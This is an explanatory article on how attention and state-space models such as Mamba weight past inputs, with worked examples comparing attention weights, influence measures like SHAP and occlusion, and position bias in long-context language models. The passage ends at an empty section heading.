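# Interpreting how attention and state-space models weight past inputs

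## What is a temporal weight, and how does attention assign one?

Many machine-learning models take in a sequence, such as the words of a text or the hourly readings of a power grid, and compute each output from the inputs up to that point. A temporal weight is the number by which such a model weights one earlier input when computing an output. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, compute these weights explicitly in a step called attention. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of past inputs, and researchers recover the weights by unrolling the updates to that summary. People plot both kinds of weights against time and read the plot as a record of which past inputs the model used. Whether that reading is justified depends on how the layer computes its weights and on what "used" means.

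A grid operator forecasting electricity demand for 6 pm on a Tuesday might have hourly readings up to 5 pm. Each hour is one time step, or position, in the sequence. (In text, the time steps are tokens, the words or word fragments into which a language model splits its input.) An input's lag is the number of steps by which it precedes the step being computed, so the 5 pm reading has lag 1, Monday's 6 pm reading has lag 24 and last Tuesday's 6 pm reading has lag 168. A forecasting model's look-back window is the stretch of past steps it receives. A 168-hour window covers exactly one week, and given how households and offices use power, we would expect lags 1, 24 and 168 to matter.

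A very simple forecaster could add 0.5 of the reading at lag 1, 0.3 of the reading at lag 24 and 0.2 of the reading at lag 168, using the same weights every hour of the year. Attention also forms a weighted average, but it computes new weights for every window. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), which estimates trend inflation with a neural network, averages economic indicators over the current and past months, and gives more weight to the recent past and to months whose conditions resemble the current one. A grid forecaster that did the same would give more weight to readings from last Thursday's heatwave when today is also hot.

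### From scores to weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard form of attention as part of the transformer, a model for machine translation. An attention layer receives one vector, a list of numbers, for each time step. It multiplies that vector by each of three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the step being computed and the key of an earlier step together determine how much weight the earlier step gets. The value is the content that the earlier step passes on.

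The layer scores each key by taking its dot product with the query and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries of the query and key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without the division, large dot products would push the next operation into a region where learning almost stops.

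That next operation, the softmax, exponentiates every score and divides by the total. For the step $t$ now being computed and an earlier step $s$:

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $a_{t,s}$ is the attention weight and $o_t$ is the output. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, even when no step in the window is useful. One step's weight can therefore rise only if others fall. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A step that scores one point above another gets about 2.7 times its weight, whatever the two scores are.

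The causal mask limits the sums to steps up to $t$. Before the softmax, the layer sets the score of every later step to minus infinity, which gives that step a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, a model trained to predict each next token could copy it from the input.

The mask does not cover the learned matrices, though, so even under a strict mask the weight on a past month can reflect years that had not happened yet. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) illustrates this with a regression rewritten as a simplified attention layer. Fitted on data from the early 1970s to the 2000s, the regression treats US inflation in March 1974 and February 1978 as similar, because both months look alike next to the calm 1990s. It would place them far apart if it were fitted only on data up to January 1978.

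The formula does not depend on the order of the inputs, so shuffling the hours would leave each hour's score unchanged. Transformers therefore add to each input a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the input's position. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of many wavelengths. Scores then depend on both content and position, and one cannot tell from the weight alone which of them produced it.

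Suppose a layer computes its output from four time steps with scores 2, 0, 0 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 1, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 12.11, gives attention weights of about 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22. If the values at these steps are the single numbers 0.1, 5, 0 and 1, multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of 0.06, 0.41, 0 and 0.22, and an output of 0.70. Step 1 has the largest weight but supplies less than a tenth of the output, while step 2 supplies more than half with a weight of 0.08.

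In trained models too, a token can receive a large weight and contribute little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined BERT, a language model from Google, on 992 Wikipedia passages. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights, but the vectors it passed on were short. Across the model, larger weights on this marker tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two tended to cancel. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Averaging therefore would not remove the gap between weight and contribution, because it is widest at particular tokens, which are also the ones that stand out most in a plot of the weights.

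### Heads, layers and the residual path

A transformer computes many sets of attention weights. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices, then joins their outputs and mixes them with another matrix. The original model's encoder, which processes the input text, had six layers with eight heads each, so it produced 48 weight distributions for every position. Reporting a single attention weight on lag 24 therefore requires choosing a layer and a head, or averaging over them, and that choice can change the reported weight.

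When attention layers are stacked, the vector at each position after the first layer also contains information from other positions. For example, the Monday 6 pm position might draw most of its content from Monday 5 pm in layer 1. If the forecasting position then gives Monday 6 pm a weight of 0.8 in layer 2, a plot of layer 2 would show a clear peak at lag 24, even though much of the information passed from that position came from lag 25.

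Each attention step also has a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output, so a position's own content passes up the network even if no head gives it weight. The layer then applies a feed-forward network, a small nonlinear function, to each position separately. The feed-forward network has its own residual connection.

Goulet Coulombe shows that a stack of purely linear attention layers, even with residual connections, reduces to a single linear predictor, so one could still read one set of coefficients off the whole network. Adding feed-forward networks and normalisation between the layers breaks this reduction because they are nonlinear. His interpretation of attention as regression then holds for one attention module at a time, given the representation that enters it, and he does not claim that it holds for the complete transformer.

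### Why people read the weights as explanations

Researchers have hoped to use attention weights to explain models since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues listed as a side benefit that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the syntax of a sentence. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, a survey by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), classifies attention under inherently interpretable models, on the premise that the weights correspond to the relative importance of the input segments. The weights are also convenient because they are available as soon as the model has run. They are positive and sum to 1, so they look like percentages of responsibility.

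For time series there is a better argument, which comes from econometrics. The workhorse of economic forecasting is the vector autoregression, which predicts several series from their own past by multiplying the values at each lag by a fixed matrix of coefficients and adding up. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, show that a single attention layer with a look-back window of $L$ steps produces a forecast of the same form:

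$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i \, v(y_{t-i})$$

This is a weighted average of transformed lags, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on lag $i$ and $v$ is the learned map from an observation to its value. It is also a form of kernel smoother, which statisticians use to estimate a quantity by averaging over similar cases. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes attention as a kernel smoother whose measure of similarity is also learned in training.

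Chen and Wang warn against treating $a_{24}$ as the effect of yesterday's demand on today's forecast, even if attention is an autoregression with flexible weights. Economists study such effects with impulse responses, which trace how a shock to one variable moves the system over the following periods. An impulse response is a function of fixed coefficients, and attention has none because it recomputes its weights for every window. The same trained model can produce quite different lag profiles for a stormy week and a quiet week.

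The obstacle remains even within a single window. Suppose Monday's 6 pm reading had been 100 megawatts higher. Its value and key would both change, and the new key would change its score. The softmax would then redistribute weight across all 168 lags. The forecast would change, but not necessarily by 100 times $a_{24}$. It could even fall, although $a_{24}$ is always positive, because the value map can turn a higher reading into a lower forecast.

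Snellman (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network*, uses a transformer to condense several economic series into one index of activity. Each token is one variable at one lag, so the attention weights form a grid of variables by lags. Snellman averages the heads of the last layer and tracks the grid over time. In simulated data, the pattern shifts abruptly when the process changes regime, and a large shock appears as a peak that moves back one lag each period until it leaves the window. These patterns are useful diagnostics, but Snellman adds that the weights are not coefficients. They reflect only an input's relative importance at that moment, not the sign or size of its effect.

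Even "relative importance" overstates what an attention weight measures. Snellman defends the term by arguing that attention is the only operation in the model where different inputs act on each other directly, so what is important there plausibly describes the end result too. This shows that information from other time steps has to pass through attention, but how much passes also depends on the values. In BERT, for example, the separator token receives a large weight but passes on little information.

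### Weight, influence and accuracy

Three quantities are easy to mix up here, partly because people call all of them "importance" and plot all of them against position.

The attention weight is a number inside one head of one layer. One reads it off a single run of the model.

Influence is how much the model's output changes when an input changes. It depends on the whole network, including every head, the residual paths and the feed-forward layers. Measuring it requires differentiating the model or intervening on its input.

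Accuracy by position is how often the model is right when the required information is at a given position in the input. One can measure it in a language model by hiding a fact at different depths of a long text, asking a question about it, and recording the share of correct answers at each depth. For a forecasting model, one could construct series whose next value depends on the reading at a single lag, vary that lag, and compare the errors. Unlike weight and influence, which are defined for any input, accuracy can be measured only when there is a right answer to compare with.

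None of these three quantities determines the others. A head can put 0.6 of its weight on a step that has almost no influence. A faulty meter reading can have a strong influence and make the forecast worse. A model can also answer well from the middle of a text even though the average weight there is low, if the weight rises when the relevant fact is present. A finding that "the model neglects the middle" could refer to any of these quantities, and each meaning needs its own evidence.

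### Three ways to measure influence

The gradient of the output with respect to each input takes the least computation of these measures, because one backward pass through the network computes it for the whole window. Zhao and colleagues give the usual importance score as its absolute value, $|\partial f/\partial x_t|$ for time step $t$. The gradient describes only very small changes, so an input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the model's response has levelled off at the current reading. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input.

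Occlusion removes an input and measures how the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set words or parts of their vectors to zero and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that the model did better without them. For time series, Zhao and colleagues describe a version that slides a blank window, a tenth of the series long, across the input. The value that fills the window can be hard to choose. Zero is harmless for many data sets, but zero demand on a power grid means a blackout, and a model's response to a blackout is poor evidence of how it handles normal demand.

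SHAP, described in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is an attribution method, meaning that it divides a model's output among the inputs. Using a rule from game theory, it starts from the average prediction, the prediction made when no input is known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change it causes in the expected prediction. Since the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one.

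The exact calculation covers every subset of the inputs. A 168-hour window has more than $10^{50}$ subsets, so in practice software approximates the result. Many approximations treat the inputs as independent, which is a poor assumption for hourly demand because the method then tests combinations that pair a summer peak at 4 pm with a winter night's demand at 5 pm.

These measures can disagree even on the four-step example. In the table, "masking" removes a step before the softmax. The SHAP column is computed with the weights held fixed and an assumed average value of 1 at every step. The output is then a linear function of the values, so by Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, each step's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its actual and average value.

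| Step | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Change in output after masking the step | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.94 | −0.55 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.41 | −0.39 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0 |

With the scores held fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to a step's value is the attention weight, so it ranks step 1 highest. Setting a step's value to zero lowers the output by the weight times the value, which ranks step 2 highest. Masking step 1 has the largest effect of all. Its weight of 0.61 passes to the other steps, step 2 with its value of 5 gets much more weight, and the output rises from 0.70 to 1.64. Step 1 contributed little to the output but kept it low by taking weight from the other steps. SHAP gives step 4 no credit because its value equals the expected value.

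So the claim that step 1 "does not matter" holds for only one of the two kinds of change. Any claim about influence must specify the change and the resulting input.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it.

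This confusion is especially likely with plots of temporal weights. An engineer who sees peaks at lags of 24 and 168 hours in a demand forecaster will find them convincing, since demand repeats daily and weekly. But the plot only matches what the engineer already knew about electricity demand, which doesn't show that the model works that way. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

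They are equally firm that someone has to verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example of a method that got this label too early is attention, whose faithfulness researchers were by then disputing. They also point out that heat maps over an input assume that its parts contribute independently of one another. Softmax weights fit this assumption poorly, as the masked step 1 shows.

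Jacovi and Goldberg, however, ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a binary verdict, assessed for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds the condition that the test must be able to refute the explanation. For the demand forecaster, one could replace the reading at lag 24 with a typical value for that hour, do the same at a lag with hardly any weight, and compare how far the forecast moves. If the two changes move it equally on most days, the peak in the plot was a poor guide to influence.

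## How does a selective state-space layer weight past inputs?

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every past step and uses all of them to compute each output. A state-space layer keeps only a fixed-size summary, called the state, which it updates once per step. By 5 pm on Tuesday, an hourly demand forecaster built this way would retain Monday's 6 pm reading only as what remains of it in the state after 23 more updates. The layer never computes a weight for that reading, but we can recover one by unrolling the updates, because each update only rescales the old state and adds a multiple of the new input.

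Mamba treats each entry of its input vector as a separate channel with its own state. For one channel, the layer first updates the state,

$$h_t = \bar{B}_t x_t + \bar{A}_t h_{t-1}$$

and then computes the output from it:

$$y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input at step $t$ (a single number), $h_t$ is the state (a list of $N$ numbers, all zero at the start) and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar{A}_t$ multiplies each number in the state by a factor between 0 and 1, so older content shrinks. $\bar{B}_t$ sets how much of the new input goes into each number in the state, and $C_t$ combines those numbers into one output.

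Earlier state-space layers used the same $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ at every step. The coefficient on a past input therefore depended only on its lag, as in a forecaster that always gives lag 24 a weight of 0.3. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) showed the limits of this with selective copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among fillers. A network with fixed coefficients reached 18.3% accuracy. Replacing its state-space layer with a selective one, which computes the coefficients from the input, raised accuracy to 97.0%.

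### Unrolling the recurrence

After the first step the state is $\bar{B}_1 x_1$. The second step shrinks this and adds the new input, giving $\bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{B}_2 x_2$. The third gives $\bar{A}_3 \bar{A}_2 \bar{B}_1 x_1 + \bar{A}_3 \bar{B}_2 x_2 + \bar{B}_3 x_3$. Every further step multiplies everything already in the state by one more factor. Applying $C_i$ to the state at step $i$ gives the output as a weighted sum of inputs:

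$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k \right) \bar{B}_j$$

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these coefficients for Mamba and arranged them in what they call a hidden attention matrix, with one row per output and one column per input. The coefficient $\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}$ is the hidden attention weight of input $j$ on output $i$. No approximation has been made so far, so multiplying the inputs by this matrix gives the same outputs as running the recurrence.

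$\bar{B}_j$ describes what step $j$ wrote into the state, the product describes how much of it has faded since, and $C_i$ describes what step $i$ reads out. Ali and colleagues compare $C_i$ to attention's query and $\bar{B}_j$ to its key, because $C_i$ depends on the output step and $\bar{B}_j$ on the input step. Standard attention has no counterpart to the product.

### The step size enters twice

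State-space layers descend from models of continuous time, in which a signal flows into a system and gradually drains out. To apply such a model to separate time steps, one has to choose how much time passes at each of them. That is the step size, $\Delta_t$, and Mamba computes it from the input. It then sets

$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad \bar{B}_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

where $A$ holds one negative number per state, learned in training and fixed afterwards, while $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear functions of the input at step $t$. Substituting these into the hidden attention weight, and writing $[m]$ for the $m$-th of the $N$ states, gives

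$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} C_i[m] \, \exp\!\Big(A[m] \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta_k\Big) \, \Delta_j B_j[m]$$

The step size of input $j$ scales how strongly the layer writes that input into its state, and the step sizes of all later inputs add up in the exponent that sets how much it fades. An input's effective age is therefore the sum of the step sizes since it arrived, regardless of its lag. If the 23 readings after Monday 6 pm all had tiny step sizes, the Monday reading would have hardly aged.

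Gu and Dao give two uses for varying the step size. A step size near zero lets the layer skip a filler word such as "um", leaving the state almost unchanged. A very large step size clears the state, which helps when a training sequence joins two unrelated documents.

The layer's channels start training with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, and with $A = -1$ for the slowest-fading state. If the inputs are hourly readings and the step size is a constant 0.1, that state keeps 9% of a reading after a day and practically nothing after a week. At 0.001, it keeps 98% after a day and 85% after a week. Channels in the same layer can therefore have very different memories even before training, and a lag profile averaged over channels mixes short memories with long ones.

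Training can make the memory last much longer. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed a given one earlier in the sequence, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. For a state with $A = -1$ to keep half of an item over a million steps, the step sizes have to average less than 0.0000007. This was a toy task with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, but it shows that distant inputs don't always get small weights.

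Fades in larger models can be much steeper. Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystify Mamba in Vision*, measured the per-step factor $\bar{A}_t$ in an image classifier and found averages of about 0.2 in the shallow layers and 0.6 to 0.8 in the deeper ones. A constant factor of 0.2 leaves 4% of an input after two steps, and a factor of 0.8 leaves about 11% after ten. (Whether language models built from such layers recall recent inputs best is a separate question about accuracy, which a later section takes up.)

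### A worked example

Suppose a layer has a single state with $A = -1$ and $B = C = 1$, and receives four inputs with step sizes 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At step 4, the first input has a weight of $1 \times \exp(-0.3)$, or 0.74, because the layer scaled it by its step size of 1 and it then decayed over three small steps. The fourth input has a weight of 0.10, its step size, because it has not decayed yet. If the third step size were 2 instead, the first input's weight would fall to $\exp(-2.2)$, or 0.11.

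| Input | Weight at step 4, third step size 0.1 | Weight at step 4, third step size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.01 | 2.03 |

The one large step, step 3, gives its own input a large weight and erases most of what came before. Input 1 loses 85% of its weight, though neither input 1 nor the step producing the output has changed. Input 4 keeps its weight of 0.10 because a step can only shrink the contributions of inputs already in the state. In softmax attention, raising the score of step 3 would instead shrink all the other weights by the same factor, including the one on step 4.

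As with attention, a positive weight does not guarantee that raising an input will raise the output. Suppose the four inputs are 10, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an output of 7.68. If the third input rises from 1 to 2, and this increases its step size from 0.1 to 2, the output falls to 4.84, even though the weight on the third input is positive before and after. Ali and colleagues write that each entry of the matrix captures how $x_j$ influences $y_i$, but this holds only while the matrix stays fixed.

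The figure of 1.81 depends on the rule used to compute $\bar{B}$. Ali and colleagues use $\bar{B} = \Delta B$, which approximates the exact solution of the continuous system. The exact rule, which Gu and Dao give, makes $\bar{B}$ equal to $1 - \exp(-\Delta)$ in this example. The two rules nearly agree for a step size of 0.1 (0.100 against 0.095) but not for 2 (2 against 0.86). Under the exact rule, the weights after the large step are 0.07, 0.01, 0.78 and 0.10. Anyone extracting weights from a trained model should therefore use the same rule as the model's code.

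With the exact rule, this one-state layer is also a moving average. Gu and Dao prove that for $A = -1$ and $B = 1$ the recurrence becomes

$$h_t = (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1} + g_t\, x_t$$

where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. The weights are then positive and sum to less than 1, with the remainder falling on the empty starting state. This is about as close as a state-space layer gets to the "percentages" of softmax attention, and it relies on having one state with these particular values.

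### How the weights differ from attention weights

The weights in a row need not sum to 1. In the example the total doubled from 1.01 to 2.03 when one step size changed, so a weight of 0.2 could be a fifth of the total for one output and a tenth for another. Han and colleagues also point out that a longer input vector produces a longer key and so gets a larger weight from every later step, whatever its content. This makes size and relevance harder to tell apart in an unnormalised weight. Attention that divides by the total limits the effect of vector length. When Han and colleagues removed that division from an image classifier with linear attention (a relative of Mamba, explained below), its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.4%, and a few long vectors came to dominate the last layers.

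Hidden attention weights can also be negative, since $B_j$ and $C_i$ are linear functions of the input and can take either sign. Suppose a channel has two states, with $A = -1$ and $C = -1$ for the first, $A = -2$ and $C = 2$ for the second, $B = 1$ for both, and a step size of 0.1 throughout. The weight on the current input is $+0.1$. It reaches zero about 7 steps back, becomes negative, and is most negative (about $-0.0125$) around 14 steps back. This channel compares recent demand with older demand, which is sensible for a forecaster. But Ali and colleagues plot the absolute values of Mamba's weights. In such a plot, the older readings would appear as a second, smaller bump, and readers couldn't see that they affect the output in the opposite direction.

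In that example, each state contributes its own term to the weight, and the terms can cancel. At lag 7 the two states contribute about $+0.05$ and $-0.05$, so the weight is roughly zero even though both states still hold a trace of the reading. A later step with a different $C$ could recover either trace.

A Mamba layer also has far more matrices to inspect than a transformer layer. A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head, while a Mamba layer has one for each of the $N$ states in each channel. Ali and colleagues compare two small image models, one with 3 heads per layer and the other with 384 channels, and estimate that the Mamba layer generates roughly $100N$ times as many matrices. Summing over the states still leaves 384 matrices, one per channel. These are not independent, because all channels share the same $B$ and $C$ and differ only in $A$ and $\Delta$. A single plot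 of "Mamba's attention" is nearly always an average, and averaging signed numbers can remove a pattern that exists in every channel.

For interpretation, the most important difference from attention is probably the way a state-space layer fades past inputs. In softmax attention, the ratio between the weights on two past steps depends on the query and those two steps' keys. In a state-space layer, it also depends on every step between them. If a heatwave reading on Tuesday at noon has a large step size, Monday's 6 pm reading loses weight relative to Tuesday's 3 pm reading, although neither reading has changed. A low weight on Monday's reading might mean that it was uninformative, or only that something striking happened later.

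A state-space layer is also more limited in how it can reweight past inputs for later outputs. With a single state, $C_i$ multiplies every weight in the row by the same number, so the relative weights of two past inputs are the same for all later outputs. With more states, the relative weights can change somewhat, because $C_i can put more weight on the slow-fading or the fast-fading states. In general, any rectangular block of the matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$ (Dao and Gu, 2024, *Transformers are SSMs*). However many later outputs there are, their rows of weights over a shared past are therefore all linear combinations of at most $N$ patterns.

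The layer therefore has to set an input's importance largely when the input arrives. Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dog that is the subject of one photograph and part of the background in another. The step size for a patch showing the dog depends only on the layer's input at that position, so the rest of the picture cannot affect it directly. This limit is less strict in a deep network, because by the later layers the vector at each position already carries information from other positions.

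### What the hidden attention matrix leaves out

The matrix describes only the state-space recurrence, which is one component of a Mamba block. Before the recurrence, the block applies a linear map, a short convolution and a nonlinear function to its input. The convolution mixes each position with the few positions just before it, so a hidden attention weight on Monday 6 pm is a weight on a blend of that hour and the few hours before it. A sharp peak in the matrix therefore corresponds to a slightly wider peak over the block's actual input. The same is true of Mamba-2, Dao and Gu's successor to Mamba. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba learns simple random sequences, describes separate convolutions in Mamba-2 for the input and for the write and read vectors.

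After the recurrence, the block multiplies each channel's output by a gate, which it computes from the current position through a separate branch. The gate cannot change the relative weights within a row, since it multiplies the entire row by one number. But if that number is close to zero, the channel contributes almost nothing at that step, whatever its weights. An average over channels that ignores the gates counts such a channel as much as an active one.

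Han and colleagues' version of the formula also includes a shortcut term, $D x_t$, which adds a learned multiple of the current input directly to the output. Ali and colleagues' matrix omits this term, so its weight on the current step is incomplete. The whole block also has a residual connection around it, like a transformer layer. Ali and colleagues deal with some of these parts when they turn the matrices into attribution methods, which a later section compares with others.

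### Mamba-2 and linear attention

Linear attention is attention without the exponential. In its simplest form, the weight of step $j$ on output $i$ is the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$. The layer can therefore keep a running sum of keys multiplied by values and apply each new query to that sum without revisiting past steps. This makes it a recurrence with a fixed-size state, in which the contributions of past steps do not decay.

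Dao and Gu connected this to state-space layers by simplifying Mamba. In Mamba each of the $N$ states fades at its own rate. In Mamba-2 they all fade by one shared factor $a_t$ between 0 and 1, which can move outside the sum over states:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = (C_i \cdot \bar{B}_j) \times a_{j+1} a_{j+2} \cdots a_i$$

The first part is a linear-attention weight, with $C_i$ as the query, $\bar{B}_j$ as the key and the input $x_j$ as the value. The second part is the fade, and setting every $a_t$ to 1 removes it, leaving ordinary causal linear attention. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), on converting trained transformers into Mamba-2 models, accordingly describes Mamba-2 as linear attention with a learnable causal mask. This mask blocks future inputs, as an ordinary causal mask does, but also scales the weights of past inputs. *DeMa* (2026), a Mamba-based model for several time series at once,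 gives the same matrix, so the formula applies unchanged to forecasting.

| Layer | Weight of step $j$ on output $i$ | What the fade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$ divided by the row's total | No fade |
| Linear attention, without normalisation | $q_i \cdot k_j$ | No fade |
| RetNet, an earlier recurrent model | $(q_i \cdot k_j)\,\gamma^{\,i-j}$ | The lag only |
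| Mamba-2 | $(C_i \cdot \bar{B}_j)\, a_{j+1} \cdots a_i$ | The inputs after $j$, up to $i$ |
| Mamba | Sum over states of read × fade × write | The same inputs, at a different rate in each state |

Mamba-2's weights are easier to interpret for two reasons. First, all the channels in a head share one matrix. A head typically has 64 or 128 channels, so with 64-channel heads, a layer with 384 channels would have 6 matrices instead of 384. Second, each weight splits exactly into two parts, one for how well two steps match and one for how much the earlier input fades between them. One can plot these parts separately, which a softmax weight does not allow, although the fade still depends on the content of the steps in between.

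The simplification also limits how a single head can weight past inputs. The channel that compared recent demand with older demand needed two states fading at different rates. In a Mamba-2 head with constant $a$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$, the weights keep the same sign and shrink steadily with lag, so a dip or a change of sign must come from differences between the inputs or from combining several heads.

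### Newer recurrences and hybrid models

*Mamba-3* (2026) changes the recurrence in three ways, each of which affects how it unrolls. First, it uses a trapezoidal rule to convert continuous time into steps. This rule uses the signal at both ends of an interval, so each update writes a mixture of the current and previous inputs, and the weight on input $j$ gains a second term from the update at $j+1$. Second, it makes the fade factors complex numbers, which rotate the state as well as shrink it, so the weights can oscillate with lag (see the section on periodic weights). Third, it offers a version in which each update takes several inputs and produces several outputs together. The coefficient linking two time steps is then a small matrix, and plotting it as one number requires choosing how to reduce it.

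Many recent models are hybrids that place a few attention layers among state-space layers, and the weights from the two kinds of layer are on different scales. Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, worked with such a model from NVIDIA, which answers questions about videos and has 6 attention layers out of 62. To speed it up by discarding about three quarters of the video tokens, they needed a score for how much each token matters to the question.

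Scoring video tokens in a Mamba-2 layer by the size of the hidden attention weight from the question's tokens, the obvious choice, worked badly. When Jiang and colleagues ranked tokens at every attention layer and at two Mamba layers between each pair of them, this score lowered average accuracy on three video benchmarks from 61.97% to 53.88%. Ranking by the match $|C_i \cdot \bar{B}_j|$ alone, without the fade, kept it at 61.47%. The gap was much smaller, 60.59% against 61.98%, when they ranked tokens at every Mamba and attention layer. They attribute the poor result to the fade, which in some layers gives the early part of a video almost no weight, however relevant it is to the question.

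Their result concerns accuracy after deletion, so it doesn't show that the full weight misdescribes the layer. The early frames do contribute little to that layer's output at the question. But deleting a token also removes it from every layer above, including attention layers that could have used it. A near-zero weight in one Mamba layer is therefore poor evidence that the model as a whole doesn't need the input.

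The same team also tested how far information spreads between positions before a given layer. They ran the model on the full video, picked the tokens with the highest scores at that layer, then ran it again on only those tokens and compared their vectors at that layer between runs. The vectors would be the same if the chosen tokens had received no information from the discarded ones. About 41% of the way up the network, with 256 frames of video cut to the equivalent of 32, the vectors differed by an angle of 45.2° in the hybrid and 22.2° in a transformer, Qwen3-VL. The two models also differ in size and original training data, so the recurrence may not explain the whole gap. Still, 45° is a large angle, and it means that a weight on one of these positions is partly a weight on other frames whose information has reached that position.

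## Why do causal transformers favour the start and end of their input?

Each layer of a transformer passes information between positions, so a late position comes to hold a mixture of many earlier inputs. The causal mask lets information move only from earlier tokens to later ones, which makes the mixing uneven. Over many layers, some positions gain influence and others lose it, regardless of their content. Researchers call this position bias. They borrow the terms primacy and recency from the psychology of memory. Primacy is greater weight, influence or recall for the earliest inputs, and recency is the same advantage for the latest. When both occur and the middle is lower, a plot of any of these measures against position is U-shaped.

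The U-shape became well known as a pattern in accuracy, but most theories about its cause concern influence. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between accuracy and influence.

### Lost in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question together with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and a search system had ranked the others as relevant to the question. The team varied the position of the passage with the answer and compared accuracy over 2,655 questions.

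Accuracy was highest when the useful passage was at the start or end of the input, and lower when it was in between. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20%. That model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the useful passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the useful one in the worst position, it did worse than with no passages. Versions of the same models built for longer inputs had nearly the same accuracy at each position whenever the input fitted both versions.

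Liu and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty lay in understanding the passages, using a task with almost no language. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle. Putting the query before the data as well as after it made performance nearly perfect. In a causal model, the vectors for the data cannot contain information from a later query, so an earlier copy lets the model use the query when it processes each pair. Repeating the query barely changed the trend for the Wikipedia questions.

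Later results are less uniform. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long-context models, placed the required fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128K tokens. Most models did best when the fact was near the end. Some, such as Llama-3, also favoured the beginning, but on long inputs accuracy was often higher in the middle than at the start, so it rose towards the end rather than following a U-shape.

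*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. It measured perplexity, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For inputs of 16K to 64K tokens, perplexity was particularly high when the fact to be retrieved lay 30% to 80% of the way through. Perplexity for facts in the middle fell substantially as training continued. A recent base model therefore still had trouble with the middle of its input, and more training reduced the problem without a change in architecture. The result covers one model and one kind of retrieval, and the strongest systems of 2026 may behave differently.

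### Following influence through the layers

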